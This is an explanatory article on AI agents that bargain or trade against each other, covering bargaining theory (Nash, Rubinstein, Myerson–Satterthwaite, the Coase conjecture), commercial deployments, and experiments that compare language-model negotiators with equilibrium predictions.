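# AI agents that bargain or trade against each other: what game theory predicts and what experiments show

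## What is being modelled when AI agents bargain or trade against each other?

AI agents that bargain or trade are programs that make offers, set prices or place orders on behalf of a person or a firm. For example, suppose the buyer of a used bicycle will pay at most $100, the seller will take no less than $60, and each leaves the haggling to a program. The buyer and the seller, who own the money and the bicycle, are the *principals*, and the two programs are their *agents*. Each agent consists of a *model*, the trained network that produces its words and decisions, plus instructions and tools that the principal or a software company adds. The two agents can run on the same model and still work for opposite sides.

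Economists call the buyer's $100 limit and the seller's $60 limit *reservation prices*. The $40 gap between them is the *surplus*, the total the two principals gain if the bicycle changes hands. At a price of $75, the buyer gets $25 of it and the seller $15. A price of $110 would be a *loss-making deal* for the buyer, who would be $10 worse off than with no deal. What a party gets without a deal is its *outside option*, which helps determine its reservation price. If a shop down the road sells an equivalent bicycle for $85, the buyer has no reason to pay this seller more than $85, and the surplus shrinks from $40 to $25.

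Usually each side knows its own limit but has to guess the other's, which makes the limits *private information*. Suppose a seller whose limit is $60 can name one final price, and knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $70 or $100. Asking $69 guarantees a sale and a gain of $9. Asking $99 gains $39 half the time, or $19.50 on average. A sensible seller therefore asks $99, and half the time a sale that would have left both sides better off falls through. Neither side has made a mistake in that case, because the seller had no way of knowing that the buyer's limit was $70.

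### From language model to negotiator

Most recent experiments use a language model, a network that takes in text and generates a continuation. To make it negotiate, someone writes instructions in ordinary language (sell the bicycle, don't go under $60, be friendly). A program gives the model those instructions and every message so far, then passes its reply to the other side. The model can also call tools, which are functions that, for example, look up recent prices or record a binding acceptance. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists who study how AI agents could affect digital markets, define these agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act for human principals.

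An agent's instructions are often its only information about its principal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes the prompt as the agent's mandate. In *Project Deal* (2026), employees of the AI company Anthropic let agents trade their belongings, and each agent's mandate came from an interview of under ten minutes. Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents swapped books for employees, gives a rough measure of how much such a short conversation conveys. Each employee chatted with Anthropic's model Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the employee's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, but the agents still got nearly four pairs in ten wrong. Anthropic attributes most of the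 market's shortfall to gaps in the agents' information about their principals, and much less to how they traded.

In textbook game theory, each player has preferences and makes its own choices. When a principal delegates to an AI agent, the principal has the preferences, but the agent makes the choices, based on a short description of what the principal wants. If that description is inaccurate or incomplete, the agent can bargain very well for something the principal doesn't want.

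### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each player, and the payoffs from each combination of strategies. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, such as dollars of surplus in the bicycle sale. A *strategy* is a plan for what the player does in every situation that could come up. "Open at $95, come down $5 each time the buyer moves up, stop at $60" is most of a strategy for the seller, but it doesn't specify when to accept an offer.

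The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is named after a story about two suspects, held separately, who can each testify against the other, but the same game can describe two rival shops. Each shop chooses once, without talking to the other, whether to cooperate by keeping its price high or defect by undercutting. The first number in each cell is shop A's payoff and the second is shop B's.

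| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other side. Defecting is therefore A's best response whatever B does, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for B. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This game has exactly one, in which both defect and get 1 each. Both shops would prefer to get 3 each, but mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either shop could then get 5 by defecting.

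A language-model agent fits this vocabulary. Given any history of messages, it produces a reply, with some randomness, so the model, instructions and tools together amount to a strategy. Game theory already includes strategies that randomise. But nobody has written the agent's strategy down. The principal who typed "be firm but fair" can't look up what the agent will do at the seventh counteroffer. The practical way to find out is to run the agent many times, as the experiments do.

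In a *zero-sum game* one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess. In a *mixed-motive game* the players have some interests in common and some in conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma is mixed-motive because both shops prefer payoffs of 3 each to payoffs of 1 each, but each would most like to undercut alone.

Haggling involves both conflict and common interest. At any price *p* between $60 and $100, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 60. These gains always add up to $40, so as long as a deal is certain, every dollar that one side wins comes from the other. Game theorists treat a fixed total like this in the same way as a total of zero. But if the talks fail, both sides get nothing. An agent that treats haggling as purely competitive, like chess, therefore risks losing its own principal's share of the $40.

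Most commercial deals leave more room for common interest than the sale of a bicycle does, because the terms affect how much there is to share. In the supply-chain game that Liang and Xu use, a buyer and a seller have to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand will be. The quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment divides it. Time can matter just as much. *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an article from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes the American spot market for fresh produce, where a box of strawberries keeps for two to three weeks and negotiations routinely use up half of that time, which hurts both sides whatever price they agree on.

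Nash equilibrium doesn't determine a single price for the bicycle. Suppose the buyer and the seller each secretly write down a price, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Both writing $62 is an equilibrium because they wouldn't trade if either the seller wrote more or the buyer wrote less. The same is true of $97 and every price in between. Predicting a single deal requires further assumptions, for example about patience.

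### Haggling, pricing and trading in a market

In the bicycle sale, two parties haggle. They exchange offers until they agree or one of them walks away, and the agreement creates the gain.

Rival sellers who set prices never negotiate with each other. Each one posts a price to its customers, sees what the others charge, and adjusts. The two shops in the table are a crude version of this, but the table omits the customers, who pay for the extra profit when both shops keep their prices high. So a willingness to find terms that suit both sides, which keeps the $40 in the bicycle sale from being lost, could look a lot like cartel behaviour in an agent that sets prices.

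In a market with many traders, such as a stock exchange, nobody has to bargain with anyone in particular. Traders submit orders to buy or sell, and the market's rules turn those orders into prices and trades. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) follows these rules from floor traders through electronic order books and high-frequency trading to AI agents, and examines whether a market can allocate scarce goods efficiently and fairly without participants revealing everything they know and want. The bicycle seller faced the same problem, but with two private limits instead of thousands. A single small order hardly moves the price, but a thousand identical orders can, which is one reason it matters how many traders run on the same model.

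### What is in use in late 2026

Most commercial systems put an agent on one side only. Walmart, the best-known case, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate tail spend, the many contracts too small to be worth a purchasing manager's time. These agents negotiate with people who work for the suppliers, which number in the thousands according to Liang and Xu. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone also run AI negotiators at scale, with binding contracts. Other vendors, including Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit, manage procurement negotiations for large buyers such as Boeing and BP.

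Individuals have a few such agents too. Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. CarEdge, an American company, offers car buyers automated negotiation with dealerships. A dealer controls which prices it discloses and through which channels, and could shut such an agent out, according to *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026), an opinion column built around an interview with CarEdge's chief executive. Some retailers are instead giving agents access. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced a gateway and a set of terms for customers' AI assistants in October. A shopping agent does not necessarily haggle, though, and a posted price leaves it little to negotiate.

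Production systems for procurement usually surround the model with safeguards. Liang and Xu list approval rules, databases that check costs, escalation to staff and human sign-off. They left all of these out of their experiments to see how the models bargain unaided. That is a sensible way to study the models, but a deployed system might have caught a disastrous contract that went through in an experiment.

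Deals with agents on both sides are much rarer, and nobody seems to have published a count of those made outside trials. Anthropic's two markets were trials among its own staff. The closest thing to a commercial system is probably NegotiateAI, the produce marketplace described in the MIT article. Four students built it with the trading platform iTradeNetwork. A matching program checks whether a seller's stock and a buyer's demand overlap on price, quantity, timing, location and quality. If they do, it opens a negotiation between two agents, each with a prompt from its company and hard-coded limits. Another program compares the resulting deal with what the other open negotiations might bring, and a human supervisor approves, changes or rejects the deal. The whole process takes 22 seconds.

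As of August 2026, a pilot with live suppliers and buyers had not yet taken place. MIT IDE reports an agreement rate above 90%, but this is across 182,812 simulated negotiations. Liang and Xu cite an international competition between AI agents with exactly that number of negotiations, so the figure presumably comes from that competition and not from real lettuce trades.

Some bargaining with AI on both sides may well go unrecorded. A supplier's salesperson could paste messages from Walmart's agent into a chatbot and send back whatever it suggests, and Walmart wouldn't necessarily notice.

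Financial firms have traded by algorithm for decades, but letting AI agents make the decisions is different. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and human relationships are valuable. These traders have a personal stake in the question.

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". In October the *Financial Times* reported that the company was asking law firms how an agent should represent a client. The report relied on unnamed people who know the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the report, Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while still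 respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. One idea it has explored is a document, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney, that the user signs to confirm the agent's task and rules. The company is also weighing how often an agent should check in with its principal during a negotiation. A Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), adds that Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, including how wary an agent should be of the other agent without becoming paranoid.

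Human intermediaries already work under rules of this kind. Colliander notes that Anthropic's researchers made this comparison in their report on the book swap. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need an equivalent certificate, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

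## What deal should two rational bargainers reach?

Any bicycle price from $60 to $100 can be a Nash equilibrium, so theorists add assumptions to narrow the range. Some list properties that a reasonable deal should have and work out which deal has all of them. Others specify the rules of the haggling, such as who makes offers and how much each side loses by waiting, and work out how rational players would behave. For the bicycle, both approaches lead to about $80 if each side knows the other's limit and they are equally patient. If the limits are private, even perfectly rational bargainers can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both.

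### Nash's rule for splitting a surplus

John Nash, who also defined the equilibrium that carries his name, started from properties of the deal. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Each possible deal gives each person some gain in *utility*, a number for how much that person wants an outcome. Failing to agree gives both a gain of zero. Nash then required the following of the deal they reach:

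1. No other available deal would give both sides more.
2. If the possible gains look the same from either side, both sides gain the same amount.
3. Taking away deals that the two wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice.
4. Changing the units of one side's utility doesn't change the deal. (Nash treats this as part of what utility means, and doesn't list it as a separate axiom.)

The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. If each side's utility equals its surplus in dollars, the product for the bicycle is (100 − *p*)(*p* − 60). At $75 this is 25 × 15 = 375. At $80 it is 20 × 20 = 400, the maximum.

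The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product of gains, with units chosen so that each side's gain from it is 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the bargainers could agree on a lottery that usually gives them the original deal and occasionally the other one, and with the right odds the product of their expected gains would exceed 1. So all the available deals fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which the gains never add up to more than 2. In that set, requirements 1 and 2 pick out a gain of 1 each. By requirement 3, removing the deals that aren't available doesn't change the choice.

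The two sides gain equal dollars only because a dollar is worth the same to both of them at every price. If the buyer instead dislikes risk, so its utility is the square root of its gain in dollars, the product of the two sides' utility gains is largest at a price of about $86.67, and the buyer keeps only a third of the surplus. Roughly, a cautious buyer pays extra to avoid ending up with nothing.

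In Nash's worked example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but the two gains can't be meaningfully compared because each man's units are arbitrary.

The buyer can gain $15 without a deal by buying the $85 bicycle at the shop down the road. This outside option changes the product to (85 − *p*)(*p* − 60), which lowers the predicted price from $80 to $72.50.

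### Taking turns to make offers

Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) models the haggling itself, which Nash's axioms leave out. One side proposes a split of the surplus. The other accepts or makes a counteroffer in the next round, and they keep taking turns, with no limit on rounds, until one accepts. Both know the size of the surplus, and both lose by waiting. Each side has a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, the fraction of its value that a gain keeps if it comes one round later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of $20 in the next round is worth $18 now.

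Nash equilibrium alone still allows almost any split. The seller could threaten to refuse everything below $95, and a buyer who believed this would pay $95. Suppose the buyer offered $94 instead. Accepting would gain the seller $34, while waiting a round for $95 would be worth 0.9 × $35 = $31.50, so a rational seller would take the $94 and would not carry out the threat. Rubinstein excluded such threats by requiring the strategies to be an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points the players never reach. Game theorists call this a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, and Rubinstein proved that this game has exactly one.

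To find it, let *x* be the share of the surplus that side 1 gets when it proposes, and *y* the share that side 2 gets when it proposes. If side 2 rejects an offer, it can get *y* a round later, which is worth *d*₂*y* now. Side 1 therefore has to offer *d*₂*y*, and has no reason to offer more:

*x* = 1 − *d*₂*y*

By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − *d*₁*x*. Substituting this into the equation for *x* and rearranging gives the proposer's share:

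*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

This derivation assumes that a side gets the same share every time it proposes. The full proof avoids this assumption by applying the same reasoning to the largest and smallest shares a proposer could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, which shows that they are equal.

Here is the result for the bicycle when the seller makes the opening offer.

| Seller's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | Seller's share | Price |
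|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | $81.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71.4% | $88.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 35.7% | $74.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3% | $80.10 |

Patience matters much more here than going first. If the buyer, with a discount factor of 0.8, makes the opening offer to a seller with a discount factor of 0.9, the price is $85.71. That is less than $3 below the price when the seller opens.

The two sides agree in the first round, even though the rules let them haggle forever. With both discount factors at 0.9, the opening offer of $81.05 gives the buyer $18.95. If the buyer refused, they could get $21.05 a round later, which is worth the same $18.95 now. A round's delay would reduce the value of the $40 by a tenth, and the proposer keeps that $4 by offering the other side exactly what waiting is worth to them now. Both sides can work this out beforehand, so neither learns anything from a rejected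 offer.

As the rounds get shorter and the discount factors approach 1, the deal between two equally patient sides approaches Nash's even split. If one side is more patient, it still gets more, however short the rounds. For example, if a seller and buyer have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 over a fixed period and make more and more offers within it, the seller's share approaches about 68%, whoever makes the first offer.

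Getting more turns to make offers is also as good as being more patient. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) describes a version in which one side makes several offers before the other side's turn. If the seller makes two offers for each of the buyer's, and both discount factors are 0.9, the seller's share rises from 53% to 70%.

The shop down the road has a different effect here than under Nash's rule. The buyer gets $18.95 from the seller's opening offer, so it wouldn't leave for a gain of $15 at the shop, and the price stays at $81.05. The seller would have to concede only if the shop offered the buyer a gain of more than $18.95, as it would at a price of $70. So an agent that mentions the shop and fails to move the price isn't necessarily bargaining badly.

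### When each side knows only its own limit

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) drops the assumption that each side knows the other's limit. As with the secretly written prices for the bicycle, each side submits one sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the standard example, each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and both sides know this.

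A seller who asks slightly more gains half the increase on every sale that still goes through, because the midpoint rises by half as much. But it loses the sales to buyers whose bids it has just overshot. The best asking price balances these effects, and the buyer faces the same trade-off in reverse. In the equilibrium where both prices are linear functions of the limits, a seller with limit *s* and a buyer with limit *b* submit:

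Seller's price = (2/3)*s* + 1/4

Buyer's price = (2/3)*b* + 1/12

Suppose each limit in the bicycle sale could be anything from $0 to $100. The seller with a limit of $60 asks $65, the buyer with a limit of $100 bids $75, and they trade at $70. A buyer with a limit of $80 would bid only $61.67, so there would be no sale, even though one would have created $20 of surplus.

In general, the buyer's price reaches the seller's exactly when *b* is at least 1/4 higher than *s*. If each pair of limits is a point in a square with sides of length 1, trade would create a surplus in the half where *b* is higher than *s*. The region where *b* is higher by at least 1/4 is a triangle with two sides of length 3/4, so its area is 9/32. Trade therefore happens for about 28% of pairs, although it would create a surplus for 50%.

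The traders miss 44% of the worthwhile deals but lose only about 16% of the possible gains, because the deals that fail are the ones that would have gained them the least. Averaged over all pairs, the gain is 9/64 in this equilibrium and would be 1/6 if every worthwhile trade happened, so the traders get 27/32, or about 84%, of the maximum.

The game also has other equilibria. In one, each side names 1/2 if its limit allows that price, and otherwise names a price that rules out a trade. A quarter of pairs then trade, and they realise 75% of the total possible gains.

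### Why no procedure gets every worthwhile deal

Better rules can't improve on 84% in this example. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game does better when both limits are uniform. They also proved a more general theorem. Suppose that the two limits are independent, that each could fall anywhere in some interval, and that the intervals overlap, so neither side can be sure beforehand that a worthwhile deal exists. Then no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium with all of these properties:

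- The two trade whenever the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's, and never otherwise.
- Neither side, knowing its own limit, expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else puts in any money.

This can be proved for every possible procedure, including ones that nobody has invented yet, because an imaginary mediator could reproduce any equilibrium of any procedure. The mediator would ask both sides for their limits in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If one side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if it had a different limit, so the original wouldn't have been an equilibrium. It's therefore enough to study procedures in which both sides report their limits and honesty is a best response.

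Ausubel and colleagues give a short version of the remaining argument. A mediator can make honesty the best strategy by charging the buyer the seller's reported limit and paying the seller the buyer's reported limit whenever the buyer's limit is higher. Each side's report then affects whether a trade happens but not the price that side faces, so neither can gain by lying. But each side then receives the whole surplus, so together they receive twice what the trade creates. For the bicycle, the buyer would pay $60 and the seller would receive $100, leaving the mediator $40 short.

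In the uniform example, the mediator can't recover the money with entry fees, because a seller with a limit of 1 and a buyer with a limit of 0 expect to gain nothing from trading and would refuse to pay any fee. The mediator can't charge only the others, because it can't tell who they are. A different payment scheme wouldn't help either, because any scheme that gets every worthwhile trade and makes honesty each side's best strategy gives each side the same expected gain as this one, apart from a fixed fee. The shortfall averages 1/6 per pair, or about $16.67 if the limits run from $0 to $100.

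This is a strong theorem, but it's easy to apply it where it doesn't hold. In the earlier example, the seller had a limit of $60, the buyer's limit was $70 or $100, and the seller lost half of the possible sales. The theorem doesn't explain that loss, because any fixed price between $60 and $70 would have suited everyone. The sales failed because the seller could make a final offer and did best by asking $99. In the experiments in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), sellers of a kilogram of rice have limits between $1.20 and $2.10, and buyers have limits between $2.10 and $3.00. A price of $2.10 always works, so the theorem can't explain any failure to agree there either.

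Full efficiency is also sometimes possible when the limits can take only a few values, when one side's limit carries information about the other's, or when both sides own part of what they are dividing. Ausubel and colleagues report that two partners with uniformly distributed valuations can always transfer a business to whoever values it more, as long as neither owns more than about 79% of it. Partners who don't know whether they will end up buying or selling have less reason to exaggerate in either direction. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that enough risk aversion can also make efficient trade possible.

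In a market with *m* buyers and *m* sellers that sets one price to balance supply and demand, the loss from private information shrinks quickly as traders are added, roughly in proportion to 1/*m*². The theorem also covers only players who misstate their limits when doing so benefits them. Two agents that always told the truth could find every worthwhile deal, but an agent that lied could easily exploit either of them.

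Private information about the bicycle can prevent more trades than private information about limits. Suppose that only the seller knows the bicycle's condition, that its value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and that it is always worth 50% more to the buyer. Every sale would create a surplus. But at a price of $60, only sellers who value their bicycles at $60 or less will sell. Those bicycles are worth an average of $30 to the sellers and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses $15 on average. The buyer also loses on average at every other price, and Ausubel and colleagues show that no other bargaining procedure produces any trade either.

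### When only one side knows both limits

In the sealed-price game, 7/32 of pairs learn from their prices that a worthwhile deal exists, but have to walk away from it. They would prefer to try again, but if they had expected a second chance, they would have submitted different prices at first. Predicting what happens when bargainers can't commit to walking away therefore requires a model with repeated offers. Theorists have solved such models most fully for cases where only one side has private information.

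In the earlier example, where the buyer's limit is $70 or $100, the seller earned $19.50 on average from a single final offer. If the seller can instead make a new offer each time the buyer refuses, and both discount factors are 0.9, it earns less, even though it can start high and come down. The solution that Ausubel and colleagues give for this kind of game, applied to the bicycle, has the seller ask $75.70, then $73 and finally $70. A $100 buyer accepts the first offer two times in three and otherwise accepts the second, while a $70 buyer waits for the third. The seller earns about $11.23 on average, only slightly more than the $10 it would earn by asking $70 straight away.

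The extra offers hurt the seller because the buyer expects lower prices later. A $100 buyer gains $24.30 at the opening price, which it values the same as gaining $27 next round or $30 the round after, so any higher opening price would make it wait. In effect, the seller competes against its own future offers, and shorter rounds increase that competition. With discount factors of 0.99, the opening price is only about $70.60. Ronald Coase made a similar argument in 1972 about a monopolist selling durable goods, so economists call the general result the *Coase conjecture*. It says that if a worthwhile deal certainly exists and an uninformed seller can revise its offers very quickly, the seller will sell almost at once, for little more than the lowest-value buyer would pay.

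If the informed buyer makes all the offers, it does even better, because it can offer $60 and the seller will accept. When the two take turns, many equilibria are possible, because the seller can draw almost any conclusion about the buyer's value from an unexpected offer. With a restriction on those conclusions, Ausubel and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which, as the rounds get shorter, the price approaches what a $70 buyer would have negotiated if the seller had known its value. That price is about $65, so a $100 buyer keeps about $35 of the $40 gain from trade.

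Miceli-Barone and colleagues summarise the theory as predicting that the informed side can capture most of the surplus. That fits these examples of repeated offers, but an uninformed seller who can make a believable final offer of $99 captures nearly all the surplus from a buyer willing to pay $100. The prediction depends on who can make offers, and who can refuse to make another, as much as on who knows what. Miceli-Barone and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that the theoretical results concern procedures similar but not identical to theirs.

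### Delay as a signal

Almost immediate agreement is a strange prediction, given how long strikes and lawsuits can last. One explanation for such delays is that bargainers can prove their limits by waiting. A seller can't prove that it won't go below $75 just by saying so, because a seller with a limit of $60 can say the same thing.

Suppose a seller can have $80 now or $92 after five rounds, with a discount factor of 0.9 per round. A seller with a limit of $60 would gain $20 now or $32 later, which is worth $18.90 now, and so takes the $80. A seller with a limit of $75 would gain $5 now or $17 later, which is worth about $10 now, and so waits. The seller with less to gain from a deal also loses less by postponing it, so waiting is credible evidence of a high limit. Cramton (1992) argues in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* that delay is a more efficient signal than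 price, because a seller with a low limit can more easily imitate the prices of one with a high limit.

Cramton builds an equilibrium on this idea in which both limits are private. At first neither side makes an offer, and as the silence continues, each becomes more pessimistic about how much there is to share. Eventually the side that expects to gain more makes an offer, which reveals its limit. The other side either accepts at once or waits long enough to prove that its position is strong, then makes a counteroffer that the first side accepts. Every worthwhile deal happens after at most two offers, but the waiting destroys part of the surplus, so the result is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite.

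Cramton states that this is only one of a continuum of possible equilibria, so rational bargainers could behave this way but don't have to. An earlier paper, *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987), also lets the bargainers choose how long to wait between offers. It finds delays that don't vanish when the minimum time between offers becomes very small, in contrast to the Coase conjecture. The outcome depends on whether a side can commit to staying silent for a while, or whether everyone expects another offer as soon as the rules allow it.

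### Assumptions that AI agents may break

All of these models assume that each player knows its payoff from every deal, but an AI agent has only a description of its principal's wishes. If that description is as patchy as in Anthropic's book swap, even an agent that applies Nash's rule perfectly will often maximise the wrong product of gains. The models with private limits also assume that both sides agree on how likely each limit is, for example that every limit from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Experimenters don't always supply these odds. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, acknowledged that the game wasn't well defined when they told the agents nothing about each other's limits, and judged the results qualitatively.

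Real impatience is harder to find in a program. If two agents can finish in 22 seconds, as in the produce marketplace, their principals lose almost nothing by going another round, even if the produce is spoiling. Rubinstein's formula then predicts something close to an even split for equally patient sides, but neither side can learn anything from the other's willingness to wait if waiting loses it nothing. Deng and colleagues told some agents to be patient and others that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, then inferred the discount factors from the prices instead of assigning them. Some pair of discount factors will fit any single price inside the bargaining range, so a proper test needs a prediction about other prices, for example that the seller's share stays the same when its costs change.

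AI agents may not pursue consistent goals either. In early versions of their experiment, Deng and colleagues saw agents compromise on their minimum price or treat it as a target, and had to repeat in the instructions that the limit was absolute. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) report that leading models accept loss-making deals and fail to walk away when no worthwhile deal exists. They attribute this to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. Such agents can reach more deals than Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows, because the theorem applies only to players who won't take part at an expected loss. A high rate of agreement is therefore not by itself evidence of good bargaining.

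Finally, each side has to believe that the other is rational, and that the other believes the same of it. Rubinstein's buyer accepts $81.05 because it is sure that the seller would refuse a much lower price in the next round. A buyer who suspects that the seller would accept one should refuse and offer less. That suspicion may well be right if the seller is an agent that sometimes sells below its own limit.

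## Do language-model agents bargain as the theory predicts?

Language-model agents nearly always reach a deal when one is worthwhile, much as the theory predicts. But they take longer than rational bargainers would, split the surplus differently depending on which company trained the model, and gain little from knowing what the other side wants. The most direct evidence comes from Liang and Xu, who computed the equilibrium of their supply-chain game and compared it with how nine models played in 9,840 negotiations.

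### A game with a known equilibrium

In this game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), and the seller considers the two equally likely. Because the resale price is twice the cost, an extra unit is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best quantity is therefore 80 when demand is high and 40 when it is low. Allowing for unsold stock, the surplus is about $2,160 and $960 respectively.

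The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they never agree. The prompts give both agents the profit formulas, the odds and both discount factors, but not the equilibrium strategy. With each offer, an agent writes a message to the other side and reasoning that the other side can't see.

The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which extends subgame-perfect equilibrium to games with private information by also requiring each side's beliefs to follow from the other side's actions. If the buyer opens, its first offer reveals the level of demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agreement should take 1.25 rounds on average across the experiment's conditions.

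Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older, weaker model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen). The core experiment consisted of 2,160 self-play negotiations, with the same model on both sides. The other negotiations paired different models or changed the set-up.

### Agreement and loss-making deals

In self-play, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the maximum surplus before counting the cost of delay. Failed talks caused a quarter of the shortfall, and most of it came from badly chosen quantities. High-demand buyers, for example, ended up with 74 units on average instead of 80.

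This test is easier than it sounds because a worthwhile deal always existed, so the agents never had to recognise that they should walk away. Bergemann and colleagues found that leading models fail to recognise this.

The weakest models also agreed to unprofitable contracts more often. The prompts told every agent not to accept a negative profit, but one side did so in 19.2% of the weakest models' deals, compared with 0.6% for the mid-tier models and none for the flagships. In one case, a buyer facing low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left "a small profit margin". Its expected revenue was $2,160.63, for an expected loss of about $239.

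Nearly all of the loss-making deals came from GPT-4o-mini, which made one 36% of the time, and Qwen2.5-14B, which made one 20% of the time. These were the only two of the nine models that don't reason at length before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the weakest of the Google models, does reason, and its rate was 2.9%. However, the two non-reasoning models were also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress.

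The flagships made no loss-making deals when bargaining with models from their own company. In 1,440 negotiations between flagships from different companies, they made three, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

### Speed

The agents took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, more than twice the predicted 1.25. With a discount factor of 0.4, a gain in the third round is worth only 16% of the same gain in the first. Liang and Xu calculate that the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the maximum surplus to delay, depending on the discount factors. In equilibrium, the average loss would have been less than 4%.

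Better models didn't reach agreement faster. Flagship models took an average of 3.25 rounds, and the weakest models took 2.75. Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7% of the maximum surplus before discounting but only 51% after discounting, because it took 3.75 rounds. The best result after discounting was 79%, from Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-5.2 did get faster with more reasoning, from 2.95 rounds at the lowest setting to 2.53 at the highest.

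The way sellers open may contribute to the delay, but it can't be the main cause, because negotiations were just as slow when the buyer opened. In equilibrium, a seller opens with an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. The agents instead proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the two efficient quantities, which suits neither kind of buyer. When buyers opened, their offers usually revealed the level of demand, averaging 78 units when it was high and 42 when it was low. The agents still haggled over the price, even though they had little left to find out.

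Refusing an opening offer can be the right move. In matches against other companies' flagship models, Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus. When both discount factors are 0.9, Rubinstein's formula gives the proposer only 53%, so an equally patient opponent should refuse such an offer.

### Who gets the surplus

Theory predicts that the split depends heavily on patience. The agents' splits moved in the predicted direction, but not nearly far enough:

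| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% |

The theory predicts that lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 would halve the buyer's share, but the change made almost no difference. Only the extreme value of 0.4 changed the split much, and even then all nine models split more evenly than predicted.

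Patience still had the largest effect of the factors that Liang and Xu compared. It accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, while the model's capability accounted for 8%. But all the factors together explained only 15% of the total variation, so negotiations under the same conditions often ended very differently. The comparison didn't include the model's provider.

The split depended a lot on the provider. In self-play, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Without Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's average would be 60%. Capability predicted the split less reliably. Buyers got 38% with OpenAI's flagship and 40% with its weakest model, but 91% with Alibaba's flagship and 53% with its weakest.

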